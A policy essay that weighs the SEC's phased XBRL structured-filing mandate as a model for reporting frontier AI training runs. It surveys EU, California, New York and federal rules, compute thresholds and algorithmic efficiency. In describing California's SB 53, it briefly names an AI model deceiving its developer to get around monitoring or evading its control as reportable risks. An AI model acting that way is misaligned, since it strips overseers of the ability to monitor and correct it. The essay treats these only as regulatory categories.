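# The SEC's phased introduction of structured filing as a precedent for mandatory reporting of frontier AI training runs

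## How the SEC introduced structured filing, and why it is compared with AI reporting

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the country's securities markets and requires publicly traded companies to file regular reports on their finances. Between 2009 and 2011, it phased in a requirement that companies supply their financial statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), an open format in which each reported fact carries a label that software can read. About 500 of the largest companies started in 2009, other large companies followed in 2010, and about 8,700 smaller ones in 2011.

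Lawmakers now face a related problem with artificial intelligence. They want developers of the most capable models to report how much computing power they used in training and what they know about the models' safety, in a form that officials can compare and check. The SEC has already moved a class of companies to machine-readable reporting, in stages ordered by company size, and left extensive records of the process, so its experience is an obvious source of guidance and of mistakes to avoid.

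### What companies file, and why people retyped it

A US public company files an annual report on Form 10-K and three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q. Both forms contain financial statements, such as the income statement and the balance sheet, with footnotes that explain the numbers. In 1993 the SEC began requiring companies to file electronically through EDGAR (Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis and Retrieval), whose filings anyone can now read online for free.

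Filings on EDGAR were easy to get but hard to analyse. They arrived as plain text or as HTML, the language of web pages. HTML codes control how a number looks on a screen, but they do not identify it as net income, as a figure in thousands of dollars, or as last year's result rather than the year before's. A human reader can tell these things from headings and columns. Software could not do this reliably, partly because companies use different names for the same line. According to the SEC's *Enhancing Commission Filings Through the Use of Tagged Data* (2004), a paper that asked for public comment on the problem, anyone who wanted to work with the figures had to copy them into a spreadsheet or rely on a third party that had already extracted them.

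The third parties' customers were mostly financial firms. Cox (2006), in *Opening Remarks to the Practising Law Institute's SEC Speaks Series*, described "a global industry devoted to re-keying SEC financial information". Christopher Cox was then the SEC's chairman and the most energetic promoter of XBRL, and the speech put the error rate in analysts' valuation models at up to 28%, or higher still for numbers from footnotes. Three months later, Cox (2006), in the speech *The Interactive Data Revolution*, instead gave 28% as the share of numbers that software failed to capture correctly on its first pass, citing a study he did not name. After people had checked the output, 5% to 20% of the numbers were still wrong. That lower range is the fairer measure of the data investors were using, though it was still poor given how much companies spend on getting the original numbers right.

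### How XBRL works

XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials*, an introduction from the consortium that maintains the standard, illustrates the format with a fictional company, Acme Inc., that made a profit of $10 million in 2013. Acme's income statement might show this profit as a line called "Net income" with the figure 10,000 in a column headed 2013, under a note that amounts are in thousands of dollars.

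To report the number in XBRL, someone at Acme (or a contractor) opens the statement in tagging software and looks for the matching entry in the taxonomy, which is the official standard list of tags with their definitions. The US taxonomy follows generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), the accounting rules that American companies use, and its tag for this line is NetIncomeLoss. The software then writes a record that holds everything a reader would otherwise have gathered from the page:

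| Part of the fact | On the income statement | In the tagged data |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | "Net income" | NetIncomeLoss |
| Value | 10,000 | 10000000 |
| Unit | a note: "in thousands of dollars" | USD |
| Period | a column headed "2013" | 1 January to 31 December 2013 |
| Company | the name on the cover | the identification number that the SEC assigns to each filer |

The SEC's *Interactive Data*, a page for ordinary investors, compares the tag to a barcode. The agency compiles companies' submissions into free tables called the *Financial Statement Data Sets*. Each number in the main statements has its own row, with columns for the tag, end date, number of quarters covered, unit and value, and a filing number links the row to the company. Acme's profit would be a single row covering four quarters. One query could retrieve the corresponding row for every company in the industry, which shows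 why the agency wanted the tag.

The meaning of a number now depends on the definition of its tag, which creates new ways to make errors. The SEC's *Interactive Data Frequently Asked Technical Questions* (2009), a set of slides by a member of the agency's staff, gives an example in which the correct entry under the tag for gains and losses on the sale of property is −32000. An accountant who copies "32,000" from a line called "loss on sale" has reported a gain. If no standard tag fits a line, the company may create its own.

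The SEC's 2004 paper also described an alternative to XBRL for getting labelled data, called "fixed field" reporting, in which the filer completes a form and the system tags each box. The SEC already relied partly on this method for reports of share ownership by company insiders. It works where everyone answers the same questions. Financial statements vary too much between companies for that, so the SEC needed a format in which the filer matches tags to its own lines. A rule-maker that needs the same short list of items from every company could use a form and avoid most of XBRL's complexity.

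### From assessment to mandate

The SEC had tried tagging once before. After it adopted EDGAR, it required companies to attach Financial Data Schedules, which repeated a fixed set of items from their statements with tags. Companies had to supply the schedules until the end of 2000. The agency dropped them because the data were unreliable. The SEC said the main reasons were that companies did not build tagging into the preparation of their accounts and that some could not tell which tag belonged to which item.

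The second attempt used XBRL, a project that an accountants' institute and its partners had launched in late 1999. In July 2004, the SEC (2004) announced that it would assess whether tagging data would improve the quality and efficiency of reporting, how it would affect companies and investors, and whether the existing tags fitted the disclosures that the law required.

The SEC then ran a trial. Its *XBRL Voluntary Financial Reporting Program on the EDGAR System* (2005), a rule that took effect on 16 March 2005, let any company attach an XBRL version of its financial statements to its ordinary filings. Volunteers could start and stop as they liked, but they had to include a warning that investors should not rely on the tagged version, which was meant to test the technology.

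Few companies took up the offer. Accounting Today's *U.S. gets its XBRL in gear* reported that some 200 participants were expected before the end of 2005. Cox later offered a test group of volunteers faster reviews of their filings in return for taking part. By the time of the final rule, the SEC (2009) counted only a little over 100 participants out of roughly 10,000 companies. They were also unrepresentative. Their combined public float, meaning the market value of shares held by outside investors, exceeded $2 trillion, an average of nearly $20 billion a company. A few giants may account for much of that (General Electric asked to join the test group in 2006), but the trial was still better evidence about large companies than about small ones. It also covered only the main statements and not the footnotes, which turned out to cause much of the difficulty.

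The SEC meanwhile prepared for a compulsory program. In 2006 it hired XBRL US, the American arm of the consortium, to write a fuller taxonomy for US GAAP. It could also point to a working example in banking, where about 8,200 American financial institutions had been sending quarterly reports to regulators in XBRL since 2006.

On 14 May 2008 the commissioners voted to propose a mandatory rule, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Mandatory Filing of Financial Statements in Interactive Data (XBRL) Format* (2008) recorded the next day, and the full text followed on 30 May. The proposal drew 79 comment letters. Many supported the idea in general and objected to particulars, above all the timetable, the detailed tagging of footnotes and companies' legal liability for errors in the tagged data. The commissioners voted to adopt the rule in December 2008, with a first deadline six months later than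 they had proposed, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Votes to Finalize XBRL Filing Rules* (2008). The SEC issued the final text in January 2009. It set three starting dates, each of which applied to a company's first quarterly report (or, for some foreign companies, annual report) for a period ending on or after that day:

- 15 June 2009, for companies with a public float above $5 billion that used US GAAP. There were about 500 of these.
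- 15 June 2010, for all other "large accelerated filers" using US GAAP. This is an SEC size class that covers, broadly, established reporting companies with a float of at least $700 million.
- 15 June 2011, for everyone else, including the smallest companies and foreign companies that used international accounting standards.

For a company on the calendar year, the first tagged report covered the quarter ending on 30 June. The staggered dates gave smaller companies time to learn from the larger ones and the SEC time to make adjustments.

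The SEC wanted investors to be able to load financial statements straight into spreadsheets and compare companies without paying a data vendor, and it wanted its own staff to analyse filings faster. It also hoped that companies would eventually save money by tagging numbers early in their accounting process and avoiding repeated data entry. But it acknowledged that companies would at first most likely tag their statements as an extra step after finishing them, which is close to the arrangement it had blamed for the failure of the earlier schedules.

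The rule required companies to file the numbers they already disclosed in a second format, alongside the traditional document. The SEC called this "disclosure neutral". In 2018 the agency moved to Inline XBRL, a later version that lets people and software read the same document. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2025), 43 of the 55 forms and schedules that carry disclosures under the main provisions of securities law now require at least some machine-readable data.

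### Training runs, and why governments want reports on them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is, in practice, a very large file of numbers. A training run sets those numbers. Software feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired result, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Training the largest models can take tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

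Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws already set a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 20,000 such chips running continuously would need about two months.

Governments are interested in the number of operations a training run uses partly because a developer, who has to reserve chests of chips in advance, knows it roughly before a large run starts, when there is no model to test yet. Other things equal, models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, including at tasks that worry officials, such as finding ways to break into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. But a better training method can produce an equally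 capable model with fewer operations, which is one reason governments also ask for safety information: results of tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards in place, and accidents or misuse after release. Outsiders can observe little of this unless the developer tells them, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months before the public learns that it exists.

Reporting on frontier AI training runs poses a problem similar to the one the SEC faced. Companies hold figures that outsiders need, each company would by default describe them in its own way, and the authorities have to decide who reports first, in how much detail and with what penalty for errors.

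But the SEC's task was much easier in one respect, because companies already produced financial statements under accounting rules that had taken decades to settle. The agency only had to change the format. AI developers have no equivalent of US GAAP, so two of them could in good faith count the compute of similar training runs differently. A reporting rule for AI would have to define what the numbers mean as well as how to label them, since labels are of little use without agreed definitions.

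The difference in scale also matters. The SEC expected a mandate covering thousands of companies to create a market for cheap tagging software, and it expected late starters to learn from early ones. Neither effect is likely to be strong among a few very rich AI developers, whose reports an official could in principle simply read. The SEC was also handling information that was public anyway, whereas details of a training run may be commercially valuable or useful to an attacker. The precedent therefore cannot be adopted or rejected whole, and each of the SEC's choices has to be assessed separately to see whether it would carry over to a handful of AI developers.

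## What frontier developers must already report

Anyone writing reporting rules for AI has fewer existing reports to build on than the SEC had. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires companies to report training runs. The European Union and California have reporting laws in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted one in July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires developers to state how much compute they used. The EU does, but the figure is not public.

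### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many kinds of AI. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The chapter applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its requirements took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market by then into compliance.

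All such companies must write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. Annex XI to the Act lists the required contents, which include the model's design, the origin of its training data, its energy consumption and the computing resources used in training, which the annex suggests measuring in FLOP. The company must provide this documentation on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, but does not have to file it. It must also give technical information to firms that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is in the stricter tier for models with "systemic risk".

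The Act presumes that a model belongs in that tier once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also put a model there on other grounds, and a company can argue that its model does not belong. The company must notify the Commission, with supporting information, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before the run is over. This notice is the closest thing in current law to a report on a training run. Companies in the tier must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

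The Act does not prescribe a layout for most of these documents. The Commission convened independent experts to fill part of this gap and published their code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, a template with a field for training compute and tick-boxes that show whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model. Signatories keep old versions of this documentation for ten years. Those with a model in the stricter tier also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. The code sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

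The public summary of training data follows a separate template, also from July 2025. Companies give the size of the data in broad ranges, name the main datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most material. The template has no field for compute. Companies publish the summary when the model comes out and update it at least every six months if they keep training on new data.

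For the largest models, then, officials should receive at least a rough compute figure at the start and the full record only if they request it. Companies file everything on EDGAR by a fixed date, but a European official who wants to compare the documentation of ten models has to request it for each one.

Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves began, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Cooley, they postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, and added new prohibitions. They also widened the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The core duties for general-purpose models did not change, according to the tracking site Record of Record, which summarised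 the agreement before its formal adoption.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The law's text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have to report more.

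Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers must give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, but need not report on the model's dangers. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under their safety framework. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

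Each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework. The framework must cover the ten topics listed in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law's copy of the codified law), including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its protection of unreleased models against theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, which gives the document some force but also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

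Developers also send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, both exempt from public-records requests. The first covers models that a company uses internally but has not released, which are outside the duty to publish. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The second covers any "critical safety incident", which all frontier developers must report within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set during training) that results in injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in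 a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

None of these reports has to mention training compute. The 10^26 threshold only determines whether the law applies, and developers calculate for themselves whether they have reached it. An official who suspects that a company has crossed the threshold without reporting has no filed number to check.

The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The act sets no fine for smaller developers that violate their duties under it.

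### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with a version that copies most of SB 53, including both thresholds.

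It sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has. A large developer that wants to report on internal use less often than quarterly needs the state's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

The more important difference for a future reporting rule is that New York is setting up a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, at the large developers' expense. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner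 if something material changes, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

This statement contains nothing about training so far. But the office prescribes its form and can choose its contents, and has a general power to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore probably add a compute figure, or require a particular file format, without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such general power. The regulations that law mentions are for accepting federal incident reports in place of state ones.

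Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which requires an independent third party to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it also adds reporting requirements.

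### The federal rule that never took effect

The federal government once planned to collect more information about training than any state does now. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to obtain reports from companies developing powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024. It would have applied to US companies and individuals that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, and to those that acquired very large computing clusters.

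A covered company would have notified the bureau of these activities by email every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions included how the company secured the training process, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The answers would have been confidential.

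This design consists of a short notice followed by a questionnaire, without the taxonomy and tagging that XBRL uses. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to cross its thresholds, few enough that officials can write to each one and change the questions as the technology changes. But changing the questions makes the answers hard to compare from one year to the next.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final version of the rule.

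| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Commerce proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Never adopted |
| Trigger | General-purpose model; stricter tier above 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | As in California | Run of more than 10^26 operations, or very large cluster |
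| Compute reported? | Yes, to officials | No | No | Notice of runs above the threshold |
| Safety content | Test results, risks, serious incidents | Framework, risk summaries, critical incidents | As in California | Security measures, red-team results |
| Recipient | AI Office, national authorities | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; office in Department of Financial Services | Bureau of Industry and Security |
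| Timing | Notice within two weeks; documentation on request | At release; quarterly; incidents within 15 days | At release; quarterly; incidents within 72 hours | Quarterly |
| Published | Training-data summary | Framework, transparency reports | The same, plus list of large developers | Nothing |
| Format | Voluntary form; template for data summary | None for published reports | None for published reports; office sets form of disclosure statement | Email, then answers to questions |
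| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $10,000 or a year in prison, for wilful refusal |

### Congress, the White House and the states

American reporting duties now depend on state laws, which the federal government may override. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override state laws by passing an act, which is called preemption, but it had not done so for frontier AI by early December 2026.

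In June, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, the leading developers would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, but would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In Restrepo's view, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

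Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Parekh 2026, *AI*). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the new members to want heavier regulation but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The state laws may well remain the only American rules for some time.

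In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for a federal law requiring developers to publish regular reports on their overall level of risk. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents this as an addition to what California and New York already require. In November Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

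Such a waiting period would need better reporting than any current law requires. To enforce it, officials would have to know when a model finished training, how much stronger it was than the last one, and when the company started using it for research.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry's leading firms have shaped regulation to their own advantage, for instance through rules that hold back competitors. That is a reasonable worry about a power to block training runs, since the regulator would probably rely on the big developers for technical advice. It is a much weaker objection to a reporting duty, because a company that can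 pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford to report it.

### What securities law already brings out

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that includes its audited accounts and describes the main risks of the investment. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

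Anthropic's S-1 contains some disclosures that would interest an AI regulator. Its cover pages describe who will control the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows AI, puts the commitments to buy computing in the original October filing at roughly $800 billion. In an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose who controls them or how much computing they have committed to buy.

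Securities law is also stricter than SB 53 about false statements. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement, and good faith is no defense for the company. SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. However, the SEC does not vouch for what companies file. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

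The law is meant to inform investors, so a company must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a danger that falls mostly on other people may not qualify. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary ones. The filing reports compute as money the company will spend over many years, so readers can't calculate how many operations were used to train a particular model.

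Once a company's shares are trading, it must file annual and quarterly reports and disclose any material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging the incident material. These requirements cover only companies that sell securities to the public. Alphabet and Meta, which also train large models, have filed for years, but their accounts cover the whole group, and AI development is one cost among many.

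### Which of these reports software can read

The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to file reports in a machine-readable format. Both state legislatures declared that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information, but they standardised only the list of topics. They also let a company put its transparency report inside a longer document, such as the system card that developers often publish with a new model. Anyone who wants to compare risk assessments has to find and read each document, much as analysts once did with financial statements in HTML.

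The European templates come closer to structured filing, because every company that uses them fills in the same fields. But they are still documents for people to read, without official tags. An agency could turn them into an online "fixed field" form like the kind the SEC considered in 2004. It could do the same with the four items in a California or New York incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

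Only the financial reports of listed companies are fully machine-readable. The SEC does not require XBRL tags on the financial statements in an initial public offering, so Anthropic would not have to tag its statements until its first periodic report as a public company. Software could then retrieve its net income, but the US GAAP taxonomy has no tag for training compute.

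## Choosing who files first

The SEC phased companies in by public float, starting with the largest. In its final rule, it expected about 500 companies with a float above $5 billion to start in 2009, about 1,000 other large accelerated filers in 2010, and about 8,700 remaining companies in 2011. The 2011 group made up about 85% of all filers, so tagged data on a typical American public company became available two years later than data on the largest ones.

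The SEC had to correct its first count of companies. Its May 2008 proposal put 1,300 in the 2010 group and 10,200 in the 2011 group because it mistakenly included issuers of asset-backed securities, which sell claims on pools of loans. These issuers file annual reports, but the reports usually contain no financial statements to tag.

Public float was a convenient measure because companies already stated it in their annual reports, and anyone could check it roughly against the share price. The SEC also used a measurement date that had passed by the time it adopted the rule. A company with a calendar fiscal year belonged to the 2009 group if its float exceeded $5 billion on 30 June 2008, so it knew immediately which group it was in and could not change it.

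The SEC considered accounting standards as well as size when deciding who filed first. Foreign companies that used international accounting standards all went into the 2011 group, regardless of size, because the list of tags for those standards needed more work and EDGAR could not yet accept filings that used it. Foreign companies that used US GAAP had to start alongside American companies of the same size. Several commenters objected that these companies faced language barriers, had less access to tagging services and might soon have to learn a second list of tags if they switched standards. The SEC kept the schedule but offered to consider postponements case by case.

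### Why the largest went first

The SEC's phase-in started with the companies that had the most staff and money to handle an unfamiliar task, which also gave smaller companies and the SEC time to learn.

The SEC also worried about the supply of software and tagging services. Only 76 companies were in the voluntary program when the SEC analysed the costs, and the mandate would eventually create more than 10,000 customers. If they had all arrived in the same year, suppliers could have raised their prices. One utility, Florida Power and Light, complained that the price of a vendor's software had risen 65% after the SEC published its proposal. Starting with 500 companies gave suppliers time to grow before the other companies had to file.

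The best evidence on small companies came from Japan. Before making XBRL compulsory in April 2008, Japan's financial regulator ran a pilot with 1,233 companies, and 768 of them answered a survey about it. Smaller companies needed 20% to 30% less time for their first filing than the largest ones did. Small companies tend to have simpler accounts, which would help explain the difference. The SEC found that the smallest American filers reported 15% to 20% fewer items than the largest.

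But the advantage shrank for the smallest Japanese companies. Their costs were about 25% higher than those of the size group with the lowest costs, though still about 15% below those of the largest companies. Also, 25% of the smallest companies missed the deadline for their first submission, compared with 5% of the largest.

The smallest companies had less work to do than the largest but finished late more often, probably because they lacked spare staff or expertise. The SEC took this as a reason to let small companies start later. The survey is better evidence of the shortage than of the benefit of a later start, because it does not show that the late companies would have met a deadline two years later. It also leaves out the 38% of pilot companies that did not respond, which may have had more trouble than the rest.

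Letting small companies start later did little harm to the public, because they still filed their statements in the ordinary format. Investors had the same information in a less convenient form.

### Whether 500 companies were enough

Commenters generally supported the schedule, though some investors and accountants thought it was too slow. The commissioners adopted it four to one, with Luis Aguilar dissenting, according to Compliance Week.

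CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, doubted that 500 companies could create a network effect, in which each company's tagged data becomes more useful as other companies tag theirs. Investors usually want to compare a company with its peers, and the peers of a company worth $6 billion include many worth less than $5 billion. The accounting firm Grant Thornton suggested starting with all large accelerated filers, which would have tripled the first group to about 1,500. EDGAR Online and UBmatrix also wanted more companies to start sooner and argued that tagging was simple and cheap, but both firms sold XBRL products or services.

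The SEC conceded that a larger first group might have made the data more valuable and encouraged companies to develop more software. But it argued that a firm schedule for every company would give suppliers enough reason to invest, while giving most companies more time to learn.

CalPERS had a stronger case than this reply suggests. The SEC itself found that two widely used data vendors already covered about 70% of filers, and it expected coverage to grow mainly among smaller companies. Most of the companies whose figures investors could not already buy were therefore in the 2011 group, while the 2009 group supplied tagged versions of data that vendors already sold. The SEC chose the order that was easiest for filers, which was nearly the reverse of the order that would have given investors the most new data.

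Starting with the smallest companies would still have been a mistake, given the Japanese results. Grant Thornton's suggestion looks like a better compromise, since the extra 1,000 companies each had a float of at least $700 million and could presumably have paid for help. The main argument against it is that many companies worried about tagging their footnotes, and nobody had much experience with that yet.

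The New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants proposed letting companies with a float below $50 million opt out for the time being, because too few analysts followed them to justify the cost. The SEC rejected the proposal, giving small companies more time but no permanent exemption. It estimated that about 1,100 filers had assets of $5 million or less, and thought exempting them would make the database less complete and less uniform.

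### Four ways to pick out AI developers

Public float would be a poor basis for choosing which AI developers file first. A private company has none, and Alphabet's depends on far more than its AI models. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute and revenue, and they could also use research spending or the measured capability of a company's models.

The SEC used size to predict how well a company would cope with filing, whereas AI laws use compute mainly to predict how dangerous a model might be. A small company can struggle with the paperwork and still have a model that officials urgently need to know about.

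| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it indicates | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before a run starts | Capability, among models built with similar methods | Developers with unusually efficient methods |
| Revenue | After the year ends | Ability to pay for compliance | Well-funded companies with little to sell |
| Research spending | From its budget, during the year | Ambition and resources | Cheap imitators, and companies that book the spending elsewhere |
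| Measured capability | After training | Danger, if the tests are good | Untested models, and models with one dangerous skill |

California and New York use both compute and revenue to decide which companies have the fuller duties. This spares small companies, but a start-up that has raised billions of dollars to build one very powerful model might have no revenue. A trigger based on research spending would cover that start-up, but a company with many businesses would have to decide how much of its spending on chips, salaries and electricity counts as AI research. Accountants have no standard way to decide this, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose a low figure.

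Exact counts of the developers that each trigger covers are hard to find. California's law does not create a public list of frontier developers, and New York's list cannot appear until its law takes effect in January 2027. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to cover at most 15 companies, including those that qualified only because they owned very large computing clusters. The state laws apply their revenue test only to developers that already meet the compute test, so the number of "large frontier developers" is probably smaller still. Lawmakers could set a spending trigger to cover much the same companies, since training at this scale requires a large budget.

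### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Outsiders who count models above a compute threshold have to estimate each model's compute, and their estimates can be badly wrong. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high.

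The disclosure started an argument in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the internet forum LessWrong. The user who started the thread called the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large amounts of compute, and cited a clarification that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, lowered his earlier guess that one generation of Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. But he pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, used more than 10^26.

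By Kaplan's figures, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, so the law would not require transparency reports on them. The EU's lower threshold would cover more.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, meaning better methods of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how quickly such methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

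C = k × log(F) + b

The number k is the rise in score when a developer multiplies its compute by e (about 2.7) and keeps the same methods. The number b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that kept the old methods would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, to match a year of this improvement, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

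At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The table compares this with an earlier estimate of threefold gains and with the ninefold gains that Ho and colleagues estimated using only the models with the most efficient methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
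|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |

On the central estimate, then, a developer could match one of today's 10^26 models in 15 months without crossing even the EU's threshold.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of Meta's models, and the results ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, which they could not test. Kaplan's disclosure makes the bottom of that range hard to believe, but it does not show which of the higher figures is right.

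*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which uses the threefold estimate, concludes that detecting training to a fixed level of capability requires monitoring more and more compute over time, or monitoring a lot from the start. A reporting rule would therefore need a falling threshold, which would cover more companies every year, including many whose models are far behind the best.

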